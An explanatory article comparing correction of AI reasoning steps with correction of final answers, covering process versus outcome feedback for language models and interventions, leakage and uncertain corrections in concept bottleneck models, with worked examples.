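# Correcting an AI's reasoning steps or only its final answers

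## What it means to correct a step or an answer

Many AI systems reach an answer through intermediate steps that a person can read. A program that grades knee X-rays may first note whether there is a bone spur. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, may write several lines of arithmetic before it gives a total. When such a system makes a mistake, the people who oversee it can correct either the final answer or the step where the mistake arose.

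Researchers working on image models asked whether an expert could improve a model's answer by correcting a feature it had misread, while those working on language models asked what people should reward during training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used school arithmetic problems to compare training with feedback on answers and training with feedback on steps. They were motivated partly by safety, because a model trained only with feedback on its answers may learn methods that people cannot follow, or reach right answers by wrong reasoning. Correcting the steps could help with that, but it requires more of the corrector, who has to understand the task well enough to judge each step.

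### What counts as a step

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image models that work in two stages. The first stage, g, turns an image x into scores ĉ = g(x) for a list of concepts that people have chosen and named in advance, such as "bone spur" for X-rays or "wing color" for photographs of birds. The second stage, f, computes the answer ŷ = f(ĉ) from those scores alone. The concept scores are the bottleneck because the image can affect the answer only through them.

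An intermediate step in such a model is one named score on the list. An ordinary neural network, trained directly from picture to answer, also computes many intermediate numbers, but they have no names, so a radiologist who disagrees with the grade can't tell which ones to correct.

A language model's reasoning steps are sentences. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each token from the question and all the text so far. The reasoning it writes before its answer is called chain of thought, and one such text is a reasoning trace. Uesato and colleagues split a trace at its line breaks, so that each line is a step and the last line holds the answer.

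Concepts are fixed in advance, but the model writes new steps for each question, and any step may depend on earlier ones. The model can also draw on the original question while it writes each step, so the text is not a true bottleneck. Uesato and colleagues warn that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the numbers the network computes between reading and writing. A person who corrects a step therefore can't be sure that the answer depends on it.

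### One sum and two faulty solutions

Twelve boxes hold 8 pens each. The owner gives away 15 pens and sells the rest at $2 each. How much money does the owner receive? There are 12 × 8 = 96 pens. The owner sells 96 − 15 = 81 of them and receives 81 × $2 = $162.

Suppose a model gets the multiplication wrong and writes 86 pens, 71 left, $142. Outcome feedback is a label, reward or correction that depends only on the final answer, so here it marks $142 as wrong. Process feedback is a label, reward or correction for individual steps. Here it marks the 86 as wrong but the next two steps as valid, because 86 − 15 is 71 and 71 pens at $2 each bring in $142.

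Now suppose the model writes 86 pens, 81 left, $162. The multiplication is wrong again, and so is the subtraction, since 86 − 15 is 71. The two errors cancel, so $162 matches the answer key, and only someone who reads the solution line by line will fail it, at the first line. Real models also reach correct answers through faulty steps. In the test set of *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to that text still reached the correct answer.

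Researchers have used different rules for labeling a valid step that builds on a wrong one. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, then counted every step before it as correct and every step from there on as incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) left every step after the first wrong one unlabeled. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) trace each step back to the earlier steps it uses, called its premises. A native error is a step that is wrong in itself. An accumulation error is a step that is valid in isolation but has a wrong step among its premises. The rules give the following labels for the two faulty pen solutions.

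| Labelling rule | 86, 71, $142 | 86, 81, $162 |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the final answer only | wrong | right |
| Count everything from the first mistake on as incorrect | incorrect, incorrect, incorrect | incorrect, incorrect, incorrect |
| Stop at the first mistake | incorrect, no label, no label | incorrect, no label, no label |
| Separate native from accumulation errors | native, accumulation, accumulation | native, native, accumulation |

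Both rules based on the first mistake detect the cancelling errors, but they give the two solutions identical labels, even though one has a single error and the other has two. Only the last rule records that difference. Oddly, it also counts the final line of the second solution as an accumulation error because the line that produced the 81 was a miscalculation, even though the final line multiplies the right number of pens by the right price.

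Lightman and colleagues deliberately stopped labelling at the first mistake, which reduces the labelling work and makes step labels easy to compare with answer labels. For a wrong solution, both kinds of label show that there is a mistake, and the step label also shows where it is. For a right solution, they reason, both convey that every step is correct. The two labels are not equivalent for the pen solution, however, because its errors cancel out.

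### During use or during training

A correction can apply to a step or an answer, and it can be made during training or while the model is in use. People easily confuse these two distinctions. A correction made during use changes one case, while one made in training changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and so affects how it handles later cases.

An intervention is a change to an intermediate step while the model is in use, after which the model recomputes or continues. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who realises that what the model took for a bone spur is an artifact in the image. She overwrites the bone spur score, and the second stage recomputes the grade. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do something similar with language models. A person edits the written reasoning, and the system feeds the edited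 version back to the model with the question. In the pen sum, the person would change 86 to 96, and the model would ideally redo the subtraction and the final multiplication.

People can also correct only the answer while a model is in use. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied something close to the simplest form of this, in which a user replies only "try again" to a wrong answer. That reply indicates that $142 is wrong, but not whether the error is in the boxes, the giveaway or the price. Some models make very little use of this feedback. A small language model trained on problems that allowed a single attempt gave exactly the same answer over five turns in about 70% of the cases where it failed.

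None of these corrections carries over to later cases. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) notes that interventions of the kind Koh and colleagues introduced apply to a single sample, so the model can make the same mistake on the next X-ray with the same artifact. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about conversations in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. A model can often use a complaint to improve its reply, but without an update to the model the improvement is limited to that conversation, and the model may write 12 × 8 = 86 again for another user.

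The boundary is not sharp. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* describes a memory that stores past interventions and reapplies them when a sufficiently similar image appears. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that turns users' follow-up messages into a training signal, so a remark meant to fix one reply ends up changing the model's parameters. Still, most corrections fall clearly into one of four categories.

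| | In use (changes one case) | In training (changes later behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| **Step** | A radiologist overwrites the "bone spur" score, and the model recomputes the grade | People mark each line of a worked solution, and the marks become training labels |
| **Answer** | A user replies "try again" to a wrong total | A program compares the total with an answer key, and the result becomes a reward |

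### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of mostly web data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls all later training post-training, and corrections made while training a language model usually happen at this stage.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply the text they want, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that text a more probable response. For the pen problem, they might supply the whole three-line solution or only "$162". Uesato and colleagues count the full solution as a process-based target and the number alone as an outcome-based one.

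In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempt without a text to copy, a person or a program returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes behaviour that received a high reward more probable. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Nobody tells the child the correct handlebar angle; the child tries something, falls or stays up, and adjusts. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), fine-tuning teaches a language model to reproduce prepared answers, while reinforcement learning provides feedback on how useful or correct the model's own answer was.

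Reinforcement learning can correct steps as well as answers, because a reward can follow each step. Uesato and colleagues see some tendency for fine-tuning to correct steps and reinforcement learning to correct answers, but this pairing isn't necessary.

People cannot grade every attempt a model makes in training, so developers often train a second model to grade them. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer, while a process reward model learns to score each step. The two differ mainly in what their training labels depend on, rather than in where their scores appear. The outcome reward model that Uesato and colleagues built also scored every line, but all its training labels came from the final answer. Under that rule, every line of the second faulty pen solution would be labelled correct, including 12 × 8 = 86.

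### Finding the step to blame

Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. A person who reads 86, 71, $142 can do this at a glance. It is harder for a learner that receives only a verdict on the final answer. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines this situation as one in which the learner sees what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct, so any evidence about the steps has to come from the results.

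The arithmetic of training shows what goes wrong. Bista gives a simple rule for changing the parameters after one attempt:

change ∝ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here R is the reward for the attempt and b is a baseline, such as the average reward on that problem. Each term in the sum is the direction to move the parameters to make token yₜ more probable, given the question x and the text before that token. The factor (R − b) is outside the sum, so it is the same for every token.

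Suppose half of the model's attempts at the pen problem reach the correct answer, so the baseline is 0.5. The solution that ends in $142 gets a reward of 0, so its factor is −0.5. Training makes the slip less probable, as it should, but it also applies the same factor to the two valid lines that follow, making them less probable too. The solution with the cancelling errors gets a reward of 1, so its factor is +0.5, and training makes both of its errors more probable.

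Much of this averages out over many attempts, because a mistake like 12 × 8 = 86 appears more often in solutions that fail than in solutions that succeed. But that takes a lot of attempts, and longer solutions require more. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, puts typical traces at about 500 tokens for school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Several common training methods still give every token in a trace the same credit, which Zhang calls crude but workable for shorter traces. Another difficulty, which Lightman and colleagues point out, is that most of a model's solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking one more solution wrong teaches the model very little.

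### What step labels cost and who can give them

With step labels, people find the faulty steps instead of leaving that to the learner, which is expensive. Uesato and colleagues estimate that supervising an answer takes 1 to 4 tokens per question, against hundreds for a full written solution. A program could check the final answers to the competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used, but they had no simple way to automate checking the steps, so they paid people to do it. This produced about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions, or between ten and eleven per solution. *The Critical Horizon* defines a compromise that labels only every k steps. It needs fewer labels, but narrows the search for an error to a stretch of lines instead of a single line.

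The other requirement is a corrector who can judge a step, which can be hard even in school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution alongside the model's, but still removed about 20% of the data because some annotators agreed too little with the others or because the problem was ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues tested every labeller on 30 questions, admitted only those who matched the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time, and kept checking them as they worked.

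Judging steps takes more expertise outside arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where a finished design can be scored on power consumption and chip area alone, but judging the decisions that led to it takes detailed expert knowledge.

A corrector who sees only part of the problem can make a solution worse. In the solution that runs 86, 81, $162, a reader might notice that 86 − 15 is not 81 but miss the error in the multiplication above it. If the reader changes 81 to 71, the subtraction is now correct, but the model continues from 71 and changes its final answer from $162, which was right, to $142.

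## Correcting concepts in a model that reads knee X-rays and bird photographs

In the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, a corrected concept can affect the answer only through the second stage, f, and anyone can rerun f to see the effect. Even in this simple setting, an accurate correction can make the answer worse.

### Knees, birds and their labels

The knee data are 36,369 X-ray images from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. The answer is a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts are features that radiologists use to determine it, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird data are 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

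Almost any neural network can become a concept bottleneck model. The designer resizes one of its layers to hold one number per concept, then adds a training penalty for every number that differs from the true concept value. Every training image needs concept labels, but the model needs none once it is in use. For the knee X-rays, needing fewer training images partly made up for the extra labeling. A bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the images did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them.

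### Three ways to train the two stages

Independent training fits g to predict the concepts from the image and, separately, fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts. The stages first meet when the model is in use, and f then has to work from g's scores, mistakes included. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's scores, so f can adapt to the mistakes g tends to make. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

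Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The first term measures how far the predicted answer for image i is from the right one. The second adds up how far each concept score is from its true value, and λ sets the weight of that sum. When λ is zero, this is an ordinary end-to-end network, trained to go from image to answer without using the concept labels. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. When λ is small, training can push a concept score away from its true value if that improves the answer enough to outweigh the penalty.

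Before any correction, the models had the following errors. The knee X-ray error is the root mean square error, which is roughly how many grades a typical prediction is off by.

| Training | Knee grade error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary end-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |

So the bottleneck cost nothing on the knees. On the birds it did cost accuracy, and joint training won back most of the loss.

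### One correction, step by step

In an invented example, g gives a knee a bone spur score of 2 and a joint narrowing score of 1, and f averages them for a grade of 1.5. The real f for the knees was a small neural network with ten inputs. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artifact and changes the 2 to a 0. The program reruns f on 0 and 1, and the grade drops to 0.5. It doesn't rerun g, so the narrowing score stays at 1 even if the same artifact distorted that too. Later methods also update related concepts, or let the corrector express doubt.

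In the experiment, a program stood in for a radiologist. It replaced each predicted concept with the value recorded in the dataset, whether or not the prediction was wrong. It went through the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose replacement had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Replacing two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. That is a large gain for two of ten concepts, although the fixed order means they were the two most useful on average.

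Correcting concepts was more awkward for the bird photographs. In the sequential and joint models, f took raw scores with no natural maximum, so the program couldn't enter a 1 for "yes". Instead, it used a score near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. It also replaced related attributes together, since a person who looks at a wing can judge all its colour attributes at once. Accuracy improved substantially for the independent and sequential models, but only after several groups of corrections. The program chose the groups at random, and many were probably irrelevant to the bird in the picture.

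With an ordinary end-to-end network, the radiologist can only overrule the grade, so she must already know the right one. With the bottleneck, she only needs to know that there is no spur, and f recalculates the grade. This matters most when the concepts are easier to judge than the answer. For example, many people can name the colour of a bird's wing but not its species.

To correct concepts inside an ordinary network, the radiologist would first have to find them. Koh and colleagues looked for them with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a concept from a network's internal numbers. On the knee X-rays, the best probe had a concept error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, the radiologist would still need a way to change the internal numbers so that only that concept changes. Koh and colleagues also built a network that predicts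 the concepts and the answer side by side. It beat the ordinary network on both tasks, but overwriting its concepts doesn't change its answer.

### When the true value makes the answer worse

With no corrections, independent training had a slightly higher knee error than the other two schemes, but it had the lowest error once the program had replaced all ten concepts. This makes sense because only the independent f had trained on true concept values. The other two had trained on g's scores, so a full set of corrections gave them inputs unlike those in their training.

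Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01, where their main joint model used 1, and found that replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly raised its error. They attributed this to scores that were poorly aligned with the concepts. Later work has studied one cause of such misalignment, called leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named after. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that labels people in photographs as male or female, and whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team.

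An invented example shows how leakage turns a correction into a mistake. Suppose a model has a single concept, "bone spur", and must grade 100 knees as mild or severe. The true grade also depends on narrowing of the joint, for which the model has no concept. Joint training with a small λ compensates by giving higher spur scores to severe knees. A score above 0.5 counts as "spur present", and f has learned to call a knee severe when the score is above 0.75.

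| Knees | True value | Score from g | Grade from f | Grade once the true value replaces the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 without a spur, mild | 0 | 0.1 | mild | mild |
| 20 with a spur, mild | 1 | 0.6 | mild | **severe** |
| 30 with a spur, severe | 1 | 0.9 | severe | severe |

Before correction, the model gets every spur and every grade right, but afterwards it gets only 80 grades right. The difference between spur scores of 0.6 and 0.9 had allowed f to infer the narrowing, and replacing both scores with 1 removes that difference. The same thing happens when the radiologist fixes a real mistake. If g misses the spur in a mild knee and scores it 0.4, f still gives the right grade, but her accurate correction to 1 changes the grade to "severe".

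An f trained on the true spur values would learn to grade every knee with a spur as severe. It would get 80 grades right from the start and lose none under correction. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible prediction from the true concepts. Here that excess is 20 percentage points. Someone choosing between the two models by accuracy would pick the leaky one. Its concept accuracy would not reveal the leakage, since every spur score is on the right side of 0.5.

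Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage for each concept with mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the leakage score for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

In the invented example, the predicted score removes all the uncertainty about the grade, while the true presence of a spur removes about 45% of it. The leakage score is the difference, about 0.55.

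They also compared pairs of trained models that scored nearly the same on the usual measures. On one synthetic dataset, two models had concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and answer accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. When the program corrected every concept, the first did as well as an f trained on true concepts, and the second fell about 30 percentage points short. The difference was that the first passed f a probability for each concept and the second passed an unbounded score, which can carry more extra information. The loss seen in the invented example can't fully explain this drop, because the corrected model there still did as well as the honest one. The second f had presumably learned a rule that gives poor answers for true concept values.

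There were already signs of this in the 2020 bird results. The joint model was the most accurate of the three bottleneck models before correction, but correction failed to improve it. Koh and colleagues suspected their makeshift way of setting raw scores. When they trained a joint model whose f took probabilities instead, its initial error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but correction worked. Leakage can't be the full explanation, though. On the knee X-rays, replacing the network in f with a linear formula made corrections less effective, even though concept and answer accuracy hardly changed. This also happened in the independent model, and Koh and colleagues could not explain it.

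Developers therefore have to test correction directly. Parisini and colleagues point out that a fall in accuracy under correction reveals leakage in a bottleneck model, but a steady rise doesn't rule it out. In their experiments, raising λ reduced leakage but did not remove it, and training often went wrong at values above about 10. Training the stages independently and rounding every concept to yes or no before f receives it is sure to remove leakage, but it lowers accuracy somewhat.

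### Larger models and new remedies

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied concept correction to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their model scores an image on 4,751 concepts, scores the name of each class on the same concepts, and chooses the class that matches best. Corrections raised its accuracy on 50,000 test images from 81.74% to 87.06%. They fixed 41.08% of the wrong answers (about 3,750 images) and turned 2.67% of the right ones wrong (about 1,090). On the bird photographs, corrections raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16% but made 9.92% of the right answers wrong.

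In these corrections, the program added a moderate amount to the score of each concept labelled as present and left the other scores unchanged. Adding four times as much lowered ImageNet accuracy to 77.26%, below its level before any correction. Replacing all the scores with yes-or-no labels, which is closest to what Koh and colleagues did, lowered it to 49.41%. Shi and colleagues blame both the loss of the scores' finer gradations and the gaps in the labels, which count a concept as absent if the labelling program failed to detect it.

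There is also reason to discount the gain, because the corrections hint at the answer as well as describing the picture. The labels came from an object detector that Shi and colleagues ran only on concepts listed for the image's true class. In a separate check on a nearly identical model, they deleted the scores of all concepts not on that list, and accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%. This was almost the same improvement, without any information about which concepts were visible. Shuffling the labels left ImageNet accuracy at 81.08%, which shows that the match between label and concept matters, but shuffling also removes the hint.

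Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, tried to prevent leakage during training. With X for the image, Z for the network's internal representation of it, C for the concepts and Y for the answer, their objective is to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C)

The first two terms reward concepts that the network can predict well and that are informative about the answer. The last penalises whatever else the concepts carry from the image, and β sets the size of the penalty. On the bird photographs, one version of this method raised a jointly trained model's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and cut its leakage score from 4.69 to 2.01. The ordinary joint model's accuracy dipped partway through a series of corrections, while the new models' accuracy rose with each one.

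The correction curves are better evidence than the leakage scores. Galliamov and colleagues used an older leakage measure that Parisini and colleagues had criticised for giving high values to models that cannot leak. The same problem appears in Galliamov and colleagues' results, where an independently trained model with yes-or-no concepts scored 3.77, nearly twice as much as the joint model whose leakage had supposedly been reduced. It is also unclear why the method works, because they found that their ordinary concept bottleneck models retained less information about the image than the ones trained with the penalty.

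Some researchers don't want to eliminate leakage, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model held strictly to an incomplete list will be less accurate. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that leakage is harmless if the extra information survives a correction and the information about each concept stays in that concept's part of the representation. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that some leaky models become almost impossible to correct when concepts are missing.

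Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting those two conditions. They then trained bird models on incomplete lists of 50 concepts, with a separate channel for information outside the list. With a penalty on errors after full correction, the fully corrected models did slightly better on average than the uncorrected ones. But in 91.2% of the sampled orders of correction, the average loss (the quantity that training minimises) rose above its uncorrected level at some point along the way. Adding a second penalty, on any single correction that raises the loss, reduced this to 51.4%. The rises were small. The highest loss in each order averaged 0.0054 above the starting loss with the first penalty alone, and 0.0004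 with both.

### Recorded labels in place of human correctors

All of these tests used recorded or computed labels as corrections, which makes the method look better than it is. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts never misidentify a feature. They had also changed the bird labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. Correcting the model on a photograph of an unusual crow therefore gives it the typical wing colour of the species, which again hints at the answer.

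The knee labels are closer to what a real corrector would provide, since most of the concept values came from a single radiologist, while the grades had two readers and a procedure for settling some disagreements. But the Initiative recorded most of the concepts only for patients who had definite arthritis in at least one knee at some point in the study. The dataset used by Koh and colleagues has zeros for everyone else, so some of the values treated as true partly reflect the grade. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that careful studies with people are needed to show this.

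People intervene rather differently from the program. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts split their interventions almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features. Lay participants with an accurate model mostly adjusted features, and nearly 75% of their interventions changed whether a concept was present. According to the study, this suggests they were trying to understand the model by changing a concept and seeing how that affected the answer.

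## Corrections that are partial or uncertain

A program that stands in for the corrector gives a firm yes or no for any concept, but people are often less sure. A radiologist with a blurred X-ray may think a bone spur is more likely than not, and a birdwatcher can't see the tail of a bird that faces the camera. People may also have time to check only two or three concepts out of a hundred. How useful their corrections are depends on whether the model can accept a degree of confidence and whether it adjusts related concepts that nobody has checked.

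### Entering a probability

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let people correct a concept by giving a probability. Many concept bottleneck models already score each concept between 0 and 1, so they need no new components to accept one.

They tested ordinary bottleneck models and a variant called the concept embedding model. The variant keeps two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". It blends the two in proportion to the concept's probability and passes the result to f. A correction changes the proportions. The lists can also carry other information from the image, which helps when the set of concepts is incomplete.

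Collins and colleagues first experimented with simulated doubt, so that they could control how much there was. They built a dataset called UMNIST, in which the model sees ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and has to count the ones. The concepts are the ten digits. A setting δ controls the doubt. The label for a zero is a random number between 0 and δ, and the label for a one is a random number between 1 − δ and 1. They also blended each digit with one of the opposite kind, so an image labelled 0.7 is 70% one and 30% zero. They applied the same kind of smoothing to CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the model used 13 findings to predict whether a radiologist would report "No Finding".

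For models trained on firm labels, corrections became significantly less useful even at low levels of doubt. The drop was especially sharp for concept embedding models on the digits at δ = 0.6. This can happen when, for example, f adds up the ten scores. If all ten digits are ones and the corrector enters 0.7 for each, every entry favors the right label, but f counts 7 ones instead of 10.

A model trained on uncertain labels can learn that 0.7 usually means 1. Collins and colleagues found that such training made corrections more robust, even when the uncertainty in training differed from that in use, but that too much uncertainty in training did harm. One reason may be that large values of δ make some labels wrong as well as uncertain. At δ = 0.4, zeros get labels up to 0.4 and ones get labels from 0.6, so a cutoff at 0.5 still separates them. At δ = 0.6 the two ranges overlap, and one label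 in six falls on the wrong side of 0.5.

When Collins and colleagues trained on only half of the digit concepts, corrections lowered the accuracy of the ordinary bottleneck model, and uncertain corrections lowered it further.

### What people mean by "probably"

The bird photographs made it possible to study real doubt, because the people who first labelled them had marked their certainty about each group of related attributes as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These ratings have to be converted to numbers for a model to use them, and the number chosen for "probably" sometimes greatly changed the accuracy after correction.

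It is also unclear which alternatives an unsure annotator had in mind. Someone who marks a beak as "dagger-shaped, probably" may be torn between dagger-shaped and pointed but certain that it isn't rounded. Under a narrow reading, dagger-shaped might get 70%, pointed 30% and rounded nothing, while a broad reading spreads the doubt over every beak shape. Assuming broad doubt could make the corrections much less useful. Corrections worked markedly better when Collins and colleagues averaged the labels over all photographs of a species, although the averaged labels also give some information about the correct species, as the majority-vote labels of Koh and colleagues did.

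To avoid guessing what people meant, Collins and colleagues built a dataset called CUB-S by asking 89 people on a crowdsourcing site for probabilities directly. Each person judged all 28 groups of attributes for two photographs, which gave 4,984 judgements. For each group, people picked the attributes they thought plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. About half of the photographs were ones that both kinds of model had misclassified in several training runs.

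Most of the participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that attributes they rated at 70% were present about 70% of the time. This result looks better than it should because they gave many easy zeros to rare colours such as purple. On average their probabilities were too extreme at both ends, and a few people were very poorly calibrated. Entries clustered at 0, 50 and 100, and the bar started at 50. Collins and colleagues scored the ratings against the typical attributes of each species, so a person who correctly described an unusual bird could be counted as wrong.

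Even when a program applied these corrections to concept embedding models in close to the best possible order, accuracy rose quickly and then fell as the least helpful ones were added. Some corrections changed the predicted species from wrong to right, and others changed it from right to wrong. Training the models beforehand on the "guessing" and "probably" marks recovered part of the lost accuracy. However, the experiment does not separate the effects of doubt and error, because some of the 4,984 judgements were mistaken.

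### Replacing the model's probability or combining the two

Collins and colleagues let the person's probability replace the model's. If the model has a bone spur at 0.2 and the radiologist enters 0.7, the new value is 0.7 and the model's own evidence no longer counts. The alternative is to treat the two numbers as separate pieces of evidence and multiply their odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

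(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.58, which is a probability of about 0.37

The combined value is below one half because the model was more confident that there was no spur than the radiologist was that there was one.

This calculation assumes that spurs have a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the image, and that the radiologist and the model rely on independent evidence. If the same shadow influenced both, multiplying the odds counts it twice. If the radiologist can see that the model's 0.2 comes from an artifact, that number is no evidence about spurs and she is right to replace it.

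The two methods also differ when the person and the model agree. Suppose the model scores a spur at 0.95, and the radiologist agrees there is one but enters 0.7. Replacement lowers the score to 0.7, while combination raises it to about 0.98. Under replacement, a cautious person can weaken a score that was already correct. This could account for some of the damage in the experiments, where people's entries also overwrote concepts the model had right.

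### Updating related concepts

Correcting one concept in a standard bottleneck model leaves the other concept scores unchanged, but concepts often occur together. For example, a bird with a yellow breast usually has a yellow belly too. In an invented example, two concepts A and B have the following joint probabilities.

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| **A present** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **A absent** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

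Before any correction, B has a probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If a person corrects A to "present", only the top row remains possible, and B rises to

P(B | A) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

If A is absent, the same calculation on the bottom row gives 0.2. A person who is only 70% sure of A should therefore move B to a weighted average of the two:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

This assumes that what the person noticed is evidence about B only through A. A model that treats the concepts as independent leaves B at 0.5 in both cases. Its answer can still improve, because f receives the corrected A, but the person has to correct B separately.

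The choice between replacement and combination also affects B. If the model had put A at 0.2 based on the image, the same weighted average would put B at 0.32. Entering 0.7 for A would then raise B to 0.62 under replacement and to about 0.42 under combination.

### Energy-based models

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model that learns how well images, concepts and answers fit together. It computes a number called the energy, which is low when they fit well. With x for the image, c for the full set of concepts and y for the answer, the total energy is

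E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c · E_concept(x, c) + λ_g · E_global(c, y)

Three neural networks compute the three terms. The first compares the image with the answer, the second compares the image with each concept, and the third compares the concepts with the answer and captures which concepts go together. The weights λ_c and λ_g set how much the second and third terms count.

Once a person has fixed some concepts, the probability of the remaining concepts and the answer is

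p(c_rest, y | x, c_fixed) = exp(−E(x, c, y)) / Σ exp(−E(x, c′, y′))

The sum runs over every possible answer y′ and every set of concepts c′ that keeps the fixed values. Adding the probabilities over all answers gives the updated concept probabilities. In the two-concept example, the energy of each combination could be minus the logarithm of its probability. Fixing A as present leaves two combinations, with exp(−E) equal to 0.4 and 0.1, so the probability of B is again 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

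With a hundred unfixed concepts, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms for each possible answer, so Xu and colleagues avoid computing it. They let each concept take any value between 0 and 1, adjust the values step by step to lower the energy, and then round them.

On the bird photographs, the energy-based model got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for the concept embedding model. Its accuracy on single concepts was only slightly higher, at 97.3% against 96.5%, so its main advantage was making the concepts consistent with one another. Consistency is easier to achieve on this dataset than elsewhere because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a model that recognises the species can fill in the whole list. An ordinary network in the same study named the right species 82.6% of the time, so looking up the concepts for the species it named would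 have beaten the energy-based model's 71.3%.

After corrections, the energy-based model had more accurate concepts than the other models, no matter how many concepts the program corrected. But it identified the species less accurately than both the standard bottleneck model and a concept embedding model trained to respond well to corrections. Xu and colleagues explain that the other models pass everything through their concepts, so a few corrections have a large effect on the answer. In their model, E_class also links the image directly to the answer, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove that link.

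### Stochastic concept bottleneck models

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a simpler description of how concepts vary together. Their model gives each concept a raw score η, which a standard function converts to a probability. It treats the scores for an image as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution with means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of scores varies together. If a correction changes the scores of a set of concepts S to η′_S, the means of the remaining concepts become

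μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (η′_S − μ_S)

The last factor is the size of the correction, and the covariances determine how much it changes each of the other concepts. The distribution also narrows, because the correction removes some of the uncertainty.

A person says "present" rather than giving a raw score, so the method has to set the corrected score, η′. Koh and colleagues had used a score near the top of the range seen in training. Here, if the model's own score was already higher than that, the correction would lower it and push related concepts the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the score in the direction of the correction as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which is about 2.6 standard deviations for a single concept.

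Suppose two concepts, A and B, both have a mean score of −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. Their standard deviations are 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Correcting A to "present" raises its score by about 2.6, so B's mean rises by 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1, to about 1.1. Ignoring the remaining spread around the mean, this gives B a probability of about 0.74. To compute the final answer, f receives the value 1 for A.

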